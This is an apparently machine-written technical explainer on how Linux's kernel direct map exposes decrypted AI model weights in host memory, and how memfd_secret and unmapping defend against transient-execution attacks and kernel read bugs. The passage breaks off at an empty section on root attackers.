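# Hiding model weights from the Linux kernel's own memory map: memfd_secret and address-space isolation

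## What is the kernel's direct map, and how do model weights end up in it?

The Linux kernel runs with full privilege over the hardware. It allocates memory to programs, reads files, and operates the disks, network cards and GPUs. On 64-bit machines it also keeps a mapping of nearly all physical memory, called the direct map, so that kernel code can read or write that memory at any time. The direct map makes the kernel simpler and faster, but it also means that faulty kernel code can access any program's private data, even if that code has nothing to do with the program.

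Model weights are private data of this kind. They are the numbers that a neural network learns in training, billions of them in a large language model, and anyone with a copy can run the model. RAND, a nonprofit research institution in the United States, calls them the "crown jewels of an AI developer's work" because a thief who obtains them can exploit all of the developer's large investments in data, algorithms and computing power. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 security controls meant to keep weights from organized criminals and insiders. Encryption can protect the weights on disk and on the network, but an ordinary server has to decrypt them before its GPU can use them, and for a while the plaintext is in host memory, where the direct map covers it.

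### Virtual memory, page tables and the TLB

A program reads and writes memory only through virtual addresses, which the CPU translates into physical addresses. The CPU does this in units called pages, which are 4 KiB by default on x86, the architecture of Intel and AMD servers. The kernel writes, and the CPU reads, page tables that record which physical page each virtual page refers to. Paged virtual memory dates to the Ferranti Atlas computer of 1962, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Page Tables*.

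The tables form a tree. On an x86 server with four levels of tables, the CPU splits a 48-bit virtual address into four 9-bit groups and a final 12 bits. A register holds the location of the top table. The highest nine bits pick one of its 512 entries, which holds the location of a table one level down. The next nine bits pick an entry there, and so on until the fourth table gives the physical page. The last 12 bits pick the byte within the page. Each process has its own top table, so the same virtual address in two processes normally leads to two different physical pages. If there is no entry, or the entry's permission bits forbid the access, the CPU raises a page fault, and the kernel either supplies the missing page or ends the program.

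Four extra memory reads for every access would be very slow, so the CPU caches recent translations in the translation lookaside buffer (TLB). The TLB is small (the Linux kernel documentation's *Concepts overview* calls it a "scarce resource"), and programs that use a lot of memory slow down when their translations no longer fit. Huge pages reduce the number of translations needed, because a single entry higher in the page-table tree can map 2 MiB or 1 GiB of contiguous memory. When the kernel removes a page from the tables, a core that has cached the old translation can keep using it, so the kernel must also flush that entry from the TLB of every core that might hold it.

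A physical page can have more than one virtual address. For example, two programs that use the same library usually share one copy of it in RAM, which each program reaches through its own page tables. The permission bits in a page table entry apply only to that entry's virtual address, not to other addresses that map to the same page.

### A page with two addresses

The Linux kernel documentation's *Memory Management* page describes a four-level layout in which the lowest 128 TB of virtual addresses belong to the running process and are mapped differently for each process. The kernel's addresses are at the top and are common to all processes. They include the direct map, which starts at 0xffff888000000000 and has room for 64 TB of RAM; the newer five-level layout has room for 32 PB. The direct map covers physical memory in order from the beginning, so the kernel can compute its own address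 for any physical location with one addition.

Suppose a program asks for a buffer to hold weights and receives one at virtual address 00007f3a5c000000. The kernel backs the buffer's first page with the physical page at 12345000, about 305 million bytes into RAM, and the program's page tables map the virtual address to the physical one. The kernel can also reach that page at ffff888012345000, which is ffff888000000000 plus 12345000. A read from that address in kernel mode returns the same bytes. The program can't control this second mapping. If it gives up its own access with mprotect, a system call that changes the permissions on a program's memory, the kernel's address still works. Other programs can't reach the weights through either address, because their page tables don't map the lower one to this page and the entry for the higher one allows access only in kernel mode.

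Kernels built with memory randomization shift the start of the direct map by a different offset at each boot, which makes its addresses harder to guess. But the same offset applies to the whole map, so anyone who learns it can work out every page's address in the map.

The kernel keeps the direct map because much of its work involves accessing memory that belongs to other software. Before it gives a program a new page, it fills the page with zeroes so that the program can't read what the previous owner left there. When a program reads a file, the kernel copies the contents out of its own memory. Each job needs a kernel address for the page, and the direct map supplies one with almost no extra work. Without it, the kernel would have to create a temporary mapping for each job and clear it from the TLB afterwards. Kernels for 32-bit machines with a lot of RAM used temporary mappings because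 their address space was too small to map all of memory at once.

Kernel code uses the direct map constantly, so the size of the map's pages affects performance. On a server with 2 TiB of RAM, a map made of 4 KiB pages would need about 537 million bottom-level entries, which at eight bytes each take up 4 GiB. With 1 GiB pages, it needs only 2,048 entries. In *More efficient removal of pages from the direct map*, written for the Linux news site LWN, Corbet (2026) explains that the kernel uses huge mappings in the direct map when it can, to reduce pressure on the TLB. Removing scattered pages breaks those mappings into smaller pieces. He gives this as one reason direct-map removal has been slow to spread beyond memfd_secret, the system call that takes a program's chosen pages out of the map.

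### One weight file on its way to the GPU

Qwen-1.8B, a small open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about 1.8 billion weights. *Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026), a study of startup time in vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, calculates their size as 3.6 GB at two bytes each. In this example, the weights file is on a server's own SSD, and the server has a separate GPU card with its own memory.

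The SSD delivers the file by direct memory access (DMA), writing to host memory without going through the CPU's page tables. The pages it fills belong to the page cache, the kernel's in-memory copy of file contents, which avoids a second read from disk. The page cache normally lies in the direct map, so the weights are exposed before the serving program uses them, and they stay exposed after loading until the kernel reuses the memory. Encrypting the disk does not help, because the kernel decrypts the data on its way into the cache. If the owner has encrypted the file itself and only the serving program can decrypt it, the cache holds ciphertext and the plaintext first appears in the program's own memory. A file that comes over the network also passes through the kernel's network buffers, which lie in the direct map too, though an encrypted connection usually keeps the plaintext out of them.

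Operators have good reason to leave weights in the page cache. Kabakibo and colleagues ran their main loading tests with the files already cached in RAM. On an NVIDIA H100 GPU, the smallest models loaded in half a second to a second, and a 16-billion-parameter model took nearly five seconds. *DeepServe* (2025) describes a serving system whose manager predicts which models will soon need more capacity and loads their files into the page cache ahead of time. *FlashBoot* (2026) compared loaders from two starting points, one of which was /dev/shm, a file system that exists only in memory. All of these arrangements keep a complete copy of the weights in the direct map for longer.

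The serving program can get the weights from the page cache in two ways. It can read the file into its own buffer, in which case the kernel reads the data from the page cache through the direct map and copies it to the buffer with a function such as copy_to_user. That function writes to the buffer through the program's own page tables. This leaves two copies in RAM, both covered by the direct map. Alternatively, the program can map the file, and the kernel points the program's page tables at the page cache without making a second copy. *ServerlessLLM* (2024) compared the two methods using PyTorch, a common machine-learning framework, which read the checkpoint one tensor (block of weights) at a time, and Safetensors, a file format with its own loader, which mapped it. PyTorch took about twice as long.

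Mapping the file does not guarantee a single copy in memory, however. *FlashBoot* describes safetensors as the de facto standard loader, and its measurements show that safetensors handles each parameter as a separate object and makes staging copies. *The Ingestion Tax* (2026) finds that tensor frameworks generally allocate their own storage and copy the file's bytes into it. A loader can also skip the page cache with direct I/O, where the disk writes straight into the program's buffer. *ServerlessLLM* does this for speed and increases throughput by a factor of 2.1. Direct I/O helps secrecy less, because it removes one plaintext copy but leaves another in the program's buffer, which is ordinary memory and so also has an address in the direct map.

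The weights' last stop in host memory is a buffer that the GPU can copy from. The GPU also uses DMA, and the pages it reads must stay in place for the whole transfer, but the kernel may move or swap out ordinary memory at any time. So the program puts the weights in pinned memory, which the kernel has locked in place, or the GPU's driver passes them through its own staging buffer. To pin a program's existing pages, drivers call the kernel functions get_user_pages and pin_user_pages, which find the physical pages behind a buffer, return them to the driver and keep them in place until the driver releases them. The Linux kernel documentation's *pin_user_pages() and related calls* distinguishes short-term pins, such as those for direct I/O, from long-term pins for buffers that a device keeps using. Both kinds of pin leave the page in the direct map.

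The GPU then copies the weights into its own memory. An IOMMU, hardware that restricts which physical memory a device can reach by DMA, may sit between the GPU and RAM. *InstantInfer* (2026) aims to speed up the traditional procedure, in which the loader copies tensors one at a time from disk to host memory and then to the GPU. With this procedure, a staging buffer may hold only part of the model at any moment, while the page cache fills up with the whole model.

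| Where the weights lie | In the direct map? | When the copy goes away |
|---|---|---|
| Page cache | Yes, as plaintext unless the file itself holds ciphertext | When the kernel reclaims the memory and reuses it |
| Process buffer | Yes | After the program frees it and something overwrites the page |
| Pinned or staging buffer | Yes | After the program or driver frees it and something overwrites the page |
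| Memory on a separate GPU card | No | After the program unloads the model and something overwrites the memory |

The bottom row does not apply to machines on which the CPU and the GPU share the same RAM. There, according to *UMLoad* (2026), the contents of a mapped weight file enter the page cache, and the loader copies them, directly or through host staging buffers, into a GPU allocation that is also in host memory. *The Ingestion Tax* proposes skipping that copy and letting the GPU use the weights directly from the page cache. With Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model of the same family, this and the accompanying changes produced the first word of output 6.4 times sooner than the stock loader; the change of storage alone accounted for a factor of 1.6. This leaves fewer copies of the weights in memory, but the remaining one is in the page cache, and so in the direct map, for as long as the GPU is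 using it.

### Who could read the memory

A transient-execution attack can reveal the contents of kernel memory to an attacker who can't run kernel code. Modern CPUs guess what a program will do next and execute instructions ahead of time. When a guess is wrong, the CPU discards the results, but the work leaves traces, such as which data is now in the caches, and an attacker can recover information from them by precise timing. Spectre and Meltdown were the first attacks of this type to become known. Kernel code that runs speculatively can load from any address that the page tables map, and the direct map makes that nearly all of RAM. To defend against Meltdown, kernels can hide most of their address space while user code runs, but the direct map is back in place whenever the program makes a system call. *Rain* (2026), a paper from the Amsterdam security research group VUSec, showed that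 someone renting a virtual machine on Google Cloud could find out which other customers were on the same hardware and read a web server's cryptographic key. The attack took 15 hours on average and used two vulnerabilities that the industry had known about since 2018 and considered dealt with. The result doesn't show that a whole model could be stolen this way in a matter of days, because a key is a few kilobytes at most and the Qwen-1.8B file is around a million times larger.

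The benefit of hiding pages from the kernel depends on who is trying to read them, and five kinds of attacker cover the cases that matter for model weights.

Another process or virtual machine on the host starts with no access because the page tables confine it. Unless it finds a kernel bug, its main way past them is transient execution. The Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE* page describes a recent weakness of this kind, in which a virtual machine may influence the CPU's branch predictions inside the host program that runs it, such as QEMU. The flaw affects several Intel generations from Skylake onwards and AMD's Zen processors.

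An attacker can exploit some kernel bugs to make the kernel read an address it should not and return the contents. Such a bug can expose only memory that the kernel's page tables map. Because of the direct map, that usually includes the memory of every program on the machine.

The administrator account, called root in Linux, can ordinarily read the weights without exploiting a bug. It can open the weight file, attach a debugger to the serving program or load new code into the kernel, unless the machine's configuration blocks these routes.

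An attacker may gain the ability to run code inside the kernel through a malicious driver or a sufficiently serious bug. Unlike an attacker who has only a read bug, this one can rewrite the page tables, and so can give a kernel address to a page that has none.

Finally, an attacker who controls a device's firmware, or who has plugged in a device of their own, can use that device to read host memory by DMA. The device could be a network card, an SSD or the GPU itself. DMA does not go through the CPU's page tables, so removing a page from the direct map does not make it harder for a device to reach, and only the IOMMU can block this access.

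## How does memfd_secret hide a process's memory from the kernel?

The memfd_secret system call gives a program a file that exists only in RAM. The program maps this file into its address space and uses it like any other buffer, but the kernel removes the buffer's pages from the direct map, leaving them mapped only in the program's own page tables. Kernel developers call these pages secretmem. If faulty kernel code tries to read one through the direct map, the entry is invalid, so the CPU raises a page fault and the code gets no data.

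### From first touch to release

Mike Rapoport (2021), then a kernel developer at IBM, wrote the code behind memfd_secret, which is a single file of about 270 lines in Linux 6.19. A program has to call memfd_secret by number, because glibc, the usual C library on Linux, has no function for it. The kernel returns a file descriptor, the integer by which a program refers to an open file. The program then sets the file's size with ftruncate and maps the file with mmap, which returns the buffer's address.

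The mapping has to be shared. If the kernel allowed a private mapping, the first write to a page would create a copy in ordinary memory, and the data would be back in the direct map. Even though the mapping is shared, only processes that hold the file's descriptor can map it, because the file has no name in any directory. These are normally the program itself and its child processes, which inherit the descriptor. The call's only flag makes the kernel close the descriptor when a process starts a different program.

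The kernel sets aside no memory at this point. It supplies pages one at a time as the program touches them:

```
program:
    fd  = memfd_secret(0)
    ftruncate(fd, size)
    ptr = mmap(size, read and write, MAP_SHARED, fd)

kernel, when the program first touches a page:
    if the address lies beyond the file's size: return an error
    look for the page in the file's page cache
    if it is not there:
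        allocate one 4 KiB page and fill it with zeroes
        mark the page's direct-map entry invalid
        add the page to the file's page cache
        flush the old direct-map entry from the TLB
    map the page into the program's page tables

kernel, when nothing uses the page any more:
    make the page's direct-map entry valid again
    fill the page with zeroes
    return the page to free memory
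```

The kernel zeroes the new page while the page still has a direct-map address. If that address lies inside a huge mapping, the kernel has to split the mapping into smaller ones before it can invalidate a single 4 KiB entry. The program gets the page only after the TLB flush, so no core should still hold a working kernel translation for the page when the program first writes to it. If a child process later touches the same page, the kernel finds it in the page cache and maps it again without further changes. Secret pages are therefore in the page cache but not in the direct map, which normally covers the whole page cache.

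Each fault supplies one 4 KiB page, so a secret buffer for the 3.6 GB of Qwen-1.8B weights would need about 880,000 faults, each with its own direct-map change and flush.

A secret page lasts until every process has unmapped the buffer and closed the descriptor. If the program crashes, the kernel does both. The kernel then zeroes the page before it can be reused, which it doesn't normally do when a program frees ordinary pages. In the source code, the kernel restores the page's direct-map entry before zeroing it, because it needs an address to write the zeroes to, so the old contents are briefly back in the direct map.

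### What the kernel may not do with a secret page

The kernel does not swap secret pages out to disk. It marks their mapping as locked memory, as the mlock system call does for ordinary memory. It also leaves them out of core dumps, the files that record a program's memory after a crash.

Secret pages also cannot migrate. The kernel often moves ordinary pages in RAM, for example to free a contiguous stretch for a huge page, but an attempt to move a secret page returns a "busy" error. David Hildenbrand, a memory-management developer at Red Hat, explained why in an LWN discussion started by ericonr (2021), *memfd_secret() in 5.14*. The migration code would have to map the page temporarily to copy it, and Hildenbrand had been told that even a very short exposure in the direct map is a security risk, because other CPUs could leak the data in the meantime. Developers had discussed giving each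 CPU its own temporary page tables for the copy. By the same reasoning, briefly exposing a page when the kernel frees it also carries some risk, though much less than leaving the page mapped for as long as the program runs.

Secret memory counts against RLIMIT_MEMLOCK, the limit on how much memory a process may lock. When a program maps a secret buffer, the kernel checks the buffer's whole length and returns an error if it would exceed the limit. The default is 8 MiB on recent kernels. The Qwen-1.8B weights are more than 400 times that size, so an operator would have to raise the limit to hold them in secret memory.

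In a 2022 discussion about private memory for virtual machines, Hildenbrand (2022) argued that this is the wrong limit for the purpose because locked memory and unmovable memory are different things. The kernel can't swap out a page that a program has locked with mlock, but it can still move the page elsewhere in RAM. It can't move secret pages, and a lot of them can prevent it from assembling large free blocks. Rapoport (2021) had conceded part of this before the merge in *mm: introduce memfd_secret system call*, where he compared secret pages to pages under a long-term pin. He expected no real problem within the default limits, but wrote that large amounts would need a better solution in future.

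The kernel also disables hibernation, which saves the contents of RAM to disk and restores them at the next start, while any secret file is open. It counts the open secret files and allows hibernation only when the count is zero. The count goes up when a program creates the file, so according to the source code a program can block hibernation without ever accessing a secret page.

### Which system calls work on secret memory

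The kernel can still access secret memory through its user-copy functions, as Rapoport writes in the commit message and the code confirms. System calls that use those functions can therefore take pointers to secret memory. The Linux man-pages' *memfd_secret(2)* is too broad when it says that the kernel can't access the pages and that programs therefore can't pass pointers to them to system calls.

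During an ordinary read call, the kernel fills the program's buffer with copy_to_user, which uses the program's page tables, not the direct map. Those tables have a valid entry for a secret page, so the copy succeeds.

The kernel sometimes needs the physical page itself, such as when it gives the page to a device or reads the memory of a process other than the one that made the call. It uses page pinning to find the page, and any kernel code that reads the contents then uses the direct map. Rapoport's patch adds checks to the pinning functions so that they return an error for secret memory.

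| Operation | How the kernel reaches the buffer | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an ordinary file or a network socket into a secret buffer | User-copy functions | Works | Source code |
| Write from a secret buffer to an ordinary file or a socket | User-copy functions | Works, and leaves a copy in ordinary kernel memory | Source code |
| Read or write the secret file through its descriptor | None, as the file has no read or write function | Fails | Kernel self-test |
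| Read a file into a secret buffer with direct I/O | Page pinning | Fails | Source code |
| Put secret pages into a pipe without copying them (vmsplice) | Page pinning | Fails | Kernel self-test |
| Read another process's secret memory with process_vm_read or ptrace | Page pinning | Fails | Kernel self-test |
| Pin a secret buffer for a GPU or other device | Page pinning | Fails | Source code |

The test results come from *mm/secretmem: one fix and one refactoring*, a patch series that Hildenbrand posted in March 2024. His six tests cover the locked-memory limit, access through the file descriptor, vmsplice (twice), process_vm_read and ptrace, the interface debuggers use. None of them makes an ordinary read or write call on a secret buffer, so the first two rows are based on the code and Rapoport's description of it. The ptrace failure applies only to reading the memory from outside the process.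 A debugger that controls a program can still get at anything the program can read, and both the commit message and the manual page list ptrace among the routes that remain open to an attacker with enough privileges.

According to the code, memfd_secret stops a program from sending secret memory only when the kernel would send the pages without copying them. An ordinary send uses a user-copy function to copy the data from the secret buffer into network buffers, which are in the direct map. This weakens the manual page's claim that a program cannot accidentally pass secret memory to the kernel for transmission. Hildenbrand gave a similar example on LWN, of a faulty program that uses a secret area as a send buffer.

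The exception also determines how a program can load weights into a secret buffer. An ordinary read works but leaves a copy of the file in the page cache. Direct I/O avoids the page cache but fails because it needs to pin the buffer. If the file is encrypted, the program can read it into ordinary memory and decrypt it into the secret buffer with its own code, so the kernel never handles the plaintext.

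Rapoport wrote that if a use case required the kernel to have access to secret memory, the program would request it with a flag in the system call, so that the user could decide what to expose. Linux 6.19 has no such flag, so a program cannot ask for a driver to be allowed to pin its secret buffer.

### How the call got into Linux

Rapoport was discussing versions of the patch on the kernel mailing list by November 2020. Early versions took secret pages from a pool of large pages, which would have broken up fewer of the direct map's huge mappings. According to the change log Rapoport attached to version 18, he dropped the pool in version 17, in February 2021, at the request of Michal Hocko, another memory-management developer, and made the feature opt-in. The kernel therefore now takes secret pages from its general allocator, 4 KiB at a time.

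Rapoport made memfd_secret a separate system call instead of adding a flag to the existing memfd_create, which makes an ordinary file in RAM. He argued that a separate call was easier for programmers to understand and that the two shared almost no code. He chose a file over a new option for mlock or mprotect because a program can deliberately share a file by passing on its descriptor. He also hoped that a virtual machine's memory could one day come from such a file without appearing in QEMU's address space.

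In July 2021, Andrew Morton, who collects memory-management patches, sent the successor to version 18 to Linus Torvalds, who has the final say on what enters the kernel. Torvalds worried about how much memory a user could lock, because he had seen no limit in the function that creates the file. Rapoport answered that the feature was off by default and that, once it was on, users could not exceed RLIMIT_MEMLOCK. Torvalds (2021) dismissed the first point, since people would turn the feature on without knowing the consequences, but the second satisfied him. He had missed the check because it is in the code that maps the file. He accepted the patch, and the timestamps show that it went into the kernel about ten minutes after his message.

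memfd_secret first appeared in Linux 5.14. Administrators had to enable it at boot because developers were concerned that splitting the direct map's huge mappings would slow down the whole machine. A June 2023 commit turned it on by default, starting with Linux 6.5, though administrators can still disable it at boot. Rapoport wrote in the commit, listed in the change log *Commit graph*, that a discussion at a kernel developers' summit had found the effect of splitting on the kernel's data accesses to be negligible. He also expected the locked-memory limit to keep the splitting small, but that argument does not apply to an operator who raises the limit to make room for weights.

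### Bugs since the merge

Several of the bugs fixed in this code arose because much of the kernel relies on every page having a working direct-map address, and crashes when it uses the address of a secret page. In 2022 Axel Rasmussen, a developer at Google, found that a program could crash the machine by enlarging a secret file that was already in use. When the file grew, the kernel tried to zero part of its last page through the direct map. His fix lets a program set the size only once. A few months later syzkaller, an automated tool that tests the kernel with random system calls, triggered a similar crash by setting the size while another thread was touching a page for the first time. Rapoport fixed this with a lock that prevents the two operations from running at the same time.

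A more serious bug was in page pinning. The kernel normally pins a page by first finding the area of the program's memory that contains it, where it can see whether the area is secret. A faster path skips this lookup and goes straight to the page tables, so it must check each page individually. To save time, the check assumed that a secret page always carries a flag that the kernel sets when it adds a page to its lists of pages in use. However, the kernel adds pages to these lists in batches, so a new secret page could lack the flag for a while. During that time, the fast path could pin the page, and the kernel would crash when it later tried to read or write it (Hildenbrand, 2024).

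Two outside testers, xingwei lee and yue sun, reported the bug, and Hildenbrand removed the unreliable check. Before the fix, his vmsplice test failed on a page the program had just touched and passed on an older one. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-35872* (2024) lists the fixed kernels as 5.15.154, 6.1.85, 6.6.26, 6.8.5 and 6.9. The bug had existed since the call was merged, so older kernels in these series still have it unless the distributor has applied the fix separately.

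The next bug came to light in October 2025, when Google's Big Sleep, an AI system that looks for vulnerabilities, reported a race in the code that handles the first access to a page. If two threads touched the same new page at once, each could allocate a page and remove it from the direct map, but only one of those pages would end up in the file. The kernel then freed the other page before restoring its direct-map entry, so another part of the kernel could receive the page in between and crash on using it. *mm/secretmem: fix use-after-free race in fault handler* (Yang, 2025) describes the problem and fixes it by moving one line of code. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-40272* describes the window as narrow, although an attacker could widen it, and also mentions potential memory corruption.

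OSV, a public vulnerability database, rates the severity of both *CVE-2024-35872* (2024) and *CVE-2025-40272* (2025) at 7.8 out of 10. The score is based on the assumption that an attacker with an ordinary account on the machine could seriously harm secrecy as well as stability. However, the patches describe crashes, and neither Hildenbrand nor Yang reports a way to read someone else's secret memory. For an operator who keeps weights in secret memory, the bugs mainly mean that hiding pages gives local users another way to crash the machine.

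Two other flaws did affect secrecy directly. In 2021 Jordy Zomer noticed that if a program opened enough secret files, the kernel's count of them could overflow and return to zero. The kernel would then allow hibernation while secrets were still in memory. The first fix used a different type of counter, but it caused new errors and Torvalds reverted it. Matthew Wilcox replaced it with a check that refuses new secret files long before the count can overflow.

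The other flaw was in some configurations of the kernel for 64-bit Arm processors, which cannot change single 4 KiB entries in the direct map. On those machines memfd_secret appeared to work but left the pages in the direct map. *Commit graph* includes the fix, which Patrick Roy of Amazon made in October 2024 and which makes the call return an error on such machines. Rapoport's early versions checked for this, but the check disappeared between versions 16 and 17. Roy notes that the default configuration for Arm was not affected.

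### Who uses it

The documented uses of memfd_secret are for small secrets. Red Hat describes it as a way to store sensitive data such as cryptographic keys. According to *Memory Hardening*, by the password manager Bitwarden, its Linux desktop program can use either memfd_secret or keyctl, the kernel's own key storage, to hold the key for biometric unlocking while the program is locked. Such a key fits in a single 4 KiB page, well under the default limit of 8 MiB. Neither Red Hat nor Bitwarden describes storing anything as large as model weights, which would need hundreds of thousands of pages even for a small model.

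Even one page of secret memory is enough to block hibernation. In the 2021 LWN discussion, ericonr asked whether users could find out which program was blocking it, but expected few people to be affected. Another commenter doubted that distributions could ever enable a feature that breaks hibernation. Torvalds also suspected that the kernel should at least tell administrators why hibernation failed.

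Five years later, Horie (2026) reported on the forum of the Linux distribution Fedora that two PCs had stopped hibernating after a kernel update. The only reason given in the error message was that hibernation was "not configured" or not supported by the kernel. Going back to the old kernel did not help, and Horie took several days to trace the problem to Bitwarden. A bug report for Bitwarden 2026.6.1 describes the same failure on three other machines. Hibernation worked again as soon as the user closed the program, and it had worked on a fresh installation until someone logged in. Horie worked around the problem by setting an environment variable that makes Bitwarden keep its key in memory locked with mlock, or in keyctl. These reports point to memfd_secret as the cause. The mlock setting restores hibernation but puts the key back into memory that the direct map covers.

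Servers rarely hibernate, so this matters less for machines that run models. Their operators are more likely to run into restrictions on which programs may use the call. Since 2022, a patch by Christian Göttsche has let security policies, such as those of SELinux (an access-control system in the kernel), limit secret files to chosen programs. Container software such as Docker also filters system calls through a seccomp profile, a list of the calls that programs in the container may make. The call fails if the list leaves out memfd_secret, as lists that predate Linux 5.14 do. The locked-memory limit also applies inside the container, so the operator has to check both the profile and the limit before a serving program can put weights in secret memory.

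## Which attacks does hiding the pages stop?

Moving a program's weights into secret memory removes the kernel's own address for those pages, so it stops only attacks that depend on that address. The data stays in RAM, the program's page tables still map it, and the CPU still brings it into its caches whenever the program uses it.

| Attacker | Blocked | Made harder | Unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
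| Another process or virtual machine | Speculative reads through the direct map; reading the program's memory from outside | Reading the CPU's caches, which hold secret data only after the program has used it | Taking control of the program; speculative reads through the program's own page tables |
| Someone with a kernel read bug | Reads through the direct map | Reads at the program's own addresses, which work only while its page tables are active | Reads of other copies in ordinary memory |
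| Root | Reading the pages through /proc/kcore | Saving all of memory, if the operator has disabled crash dumps | Debugging or replacing the program; loading code into the kernel |
| Someone running code in the kernel | Exploits that can only copy from a direct-map address | Exploits that must reuse fragments of existing kernel code | Giving the pages a new kernel address |

### Another process on the same machine

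The kernel's self-tests show that ptrace and process_vm_read can't read another process's secret memory. A third interface, /proc/PID/mem, presents a process's memory as a file. According to the source code, it relies on the same page pinning as the other two, so it fails too. Root can use all three to read ordinary memory, and so can other programs under the same user account unless the machine restricts debugging.

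Secret memory does not stop an attacker from taking over the serving program with a debugger and making it read its own pages. An operator can make this less likely by running the program under its own user account and by letting programs debug only their own children, which is the default on some distributions.

### Speculative reads through the direct map

The direct map became a prominent security concern in 2014, when Vasileios Kemerlis, Michalis Polychronakis and Angelos Keromytis published *ret2dir*. The paper was concerned with attackers tricking a faulty kernel into using material they had prepared, not with secrets. To prevent this, newer CPUs can stop the kernel from running code, or carelessly reading data, at a program's own addresses. The paper showed that the direct map undermines this protection because it gives the same page a second address that counts as the kernel's own.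 It proposed exclusive page frame ownership, which removes a page from the direct map for as long as a program owns it. Linux never adopted this for all programs' memory, and memfd_secret does it only for pages that a program chooses.

Four years later, Spectre and Meltdown made the direct map a problem for secrecy also. Removing a page from the map stops speculative loads through it, because the CPU's memory-management unit finds no valid translation and the data never reaches the cache.

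Roy (2025), in *Direct Map Removal Support for guest_memfd*, proposes extending this protection to virtual machines by letting guest_memfd, a Linux file type that holds a virtual machine's memory, remove its pages from the direct map. He writes that "roughly 60% of speculative execution issues" could then no longer target the virtual machine's memory. He cites a table from *Quarantine* (2023), in which Hertogh, Wiesinger and colleagues list the 27 transient-execution attacks on Intel CPUs that they knew of, the usual defenses against each, and the place from which each one leaks data.

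Thirteen of the 27 attacks (48%) leak what the table calls mapped memory, meaning any data that the victim's core had legitimate access to. Another four leak from the L1 data cache, the small, fast memory closest to each core. Together they make 17 of 27, or 63%, which is probably how Roy arrived at his figure, though he does not show the count. Of the other ten, five leak from small buffers inside the core, three from registers, and two from parts of the chip that the cores share.

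The 60% is therefore a share of known attack types, each weighted equally whether or not anyone could use it in practice. The table leaves out AMD processors and everything published since 2023. It also records where the data comes from, which only partly shows whether unmapping would help. Mapped memory includes pages mapped only by the program's own page tables, and unmapping doesn't stop speculative reads through those tables. A cache can also hold data that the program has just used, and Hertogh and colleagues note that data may remain in a cache even after the kernel has unmapped it.

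The 60% figure may also be too low. Some attacks on the core's internal buffers need the kernel to load the secret first, and the kernel can't do that through the direct map once the page is unmapped. The figure is a reasonable rough estimate of the share of known attack types that unmapping would hinder, but it doesn't mean that the risk of losing a secret falls by 60%.

Unmapping is attractive because it can protect against flaws that nobody has discovered yet. The usual defenses each address one type of attack, and together they slow the system considerably. Hertogh and colleagues measured small operating-system tasks on an Intel Xeon server and found that Ubuntu's default defenses made them take almost twice as long. They propose running the kernel and the virtual machines on separate cores, which they say would stop 24 of the 27 attacks.

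### A test on three clouds

*Rain* describes L1TF Reloaded, the attack that provides the best evidence that unmapping works on real machines. L1TF is a flaw in Intel server CPUs of the Skylake generation and earlier that lets a virtual machine read anything in the L1 data cache of the core it runs on, no matter whose data it is. Cloud providers still rent out machines with these CPUs and rely on software to keep other customers' data out of the cache. The host clears the cache at many of the points where a virtual machine resumes and does not let two customers use the same core at the same time.

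The researchers got past these defenses with a second flaw, a piece of host kernel code that a virtual machine could trigger to load memory speculatively. The load went through the direct map, so it could bring any part of the host's RAM into the cache, including another customer's memory. The attack needed both flaws. In 2020, Google had tried to remove all such code from the kernel's virtualization software, but this piece remained.

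The researchers ran the attack on their own server with Linux 6.12, a machine in Google Cloud, and one in Amazon's AWS. They rented the cloud machines whole, with the providers' permission, so that no other customer's data was at risk. Each host ran one attacking virtual machine and two victims, and the targets were the private keys of the victims' web servers. The researchers had no inside knowledge of either provider's software. In the *Vulnerability Disclosure Report* of May 2025, Hertogh, Raymakers and colleagues told the providers that the attack could also list the programs its victims were running, without any prior knowledge of them.

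On all three hosts, the attack read the host kernel's memory at about one byte per second. About 95% of the bytes were correct on the researchers' own server and on AWS, but only about half were correct on Google Cloud because of an undisclosed Google defense. The attack still recovered both victims' private keys on the researchers' server and on Google Cloud. On AWS it detected the two victims but could not read any of their memory. Amazon confirmed that it unmaps customers' memory from the host, and the researchers used the attack to check that this memory was missing from the direct map.

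The three hosts differed in more than unmapping, so this was not a controlled experiment. But the attack read the AWS host kernel as quickly and accurately as it read ordinary Linux, so AWS's better result can't be due to a weaker attack. The missing mapping is by far the most likely explanation. Saidi states in *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded* that customers' data on AWS's current virtualization system is not at risk from this attack, and the test supports this claim. Amazon sponsored part of the research, according to CyberScoop, but the researchers published what the attack did obtain from AWS.

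*Rain* did not check whether customers' data was readable elsewhere on the AWS host, such as in kernel stacks or I/O buffers. It tested Amazon's own form of unmapping, not memfd_secret, which it lists as a similar defense. Both mechanisms remove the page from the kernel's direct map, so the same attack should fail against memfd_secret, but this is an inference from the design.

On six Google hosts, the attack recovered the whole key in 25 of 28 runs and took 14.2 hours on average, though the time varied widely. Finding a starting point in the host's memory took 10.9 of those hours, finding the victim's virtual machine took 2.6, finding the web server inside it took 0.3, and reading the key took 0.4. On a host that the researchers kept busy with heavy disk, network and memory traffic, all ten runs succeeded, in 15.2 hours on average. Neither provider's monitoring detected the attack during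 several months of development and testing.

Linux has since accepted the researchers' patch for the faulty code, and both providers have deployed it. Google also turned on address-space isolation on its affected machines. This feature runs most kernel code with sensitive memory unmapped.

### Kernel read bugs

Hiding the pages also stops an attacker from using a kernel bug to read a secret page non-speculatively through the direct map. The CPU raises a page fault, and the kernel normally records an error and ends the process that caused it, so a failed attempt leaves evidence. A speculative read leaves no such evidence, because the CPU discards the result without notifying the kernel.

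The same bug can still read everything that remains in the direct map, including the page tables that show where in RAM the secret pages are. Those locations help the attacker plan a second exploit, though they don't reveal the pages' contents. *Rain* argues more generally that even host data that isn't sensitive can help an attacker defeat the kernel's address randomization or find the right object to corrupt. A copy of the weights in the page cache is a more immediate problem, since the attacker can read it with the first bug alone.

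An attacker could also try to use a bug to make the kernel read from the address that the program itself uses. This works only if the program's page tables are active on the core, which usually means that the kernel is handling one of the program's system calls or has interrupted the program. When the attacker's process makes a system call, the kernel runs with the attacker's page tables, where the same address maps to different memory or to nothing. Without secret memory, the same bug could read any program's data at any time.

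### Root

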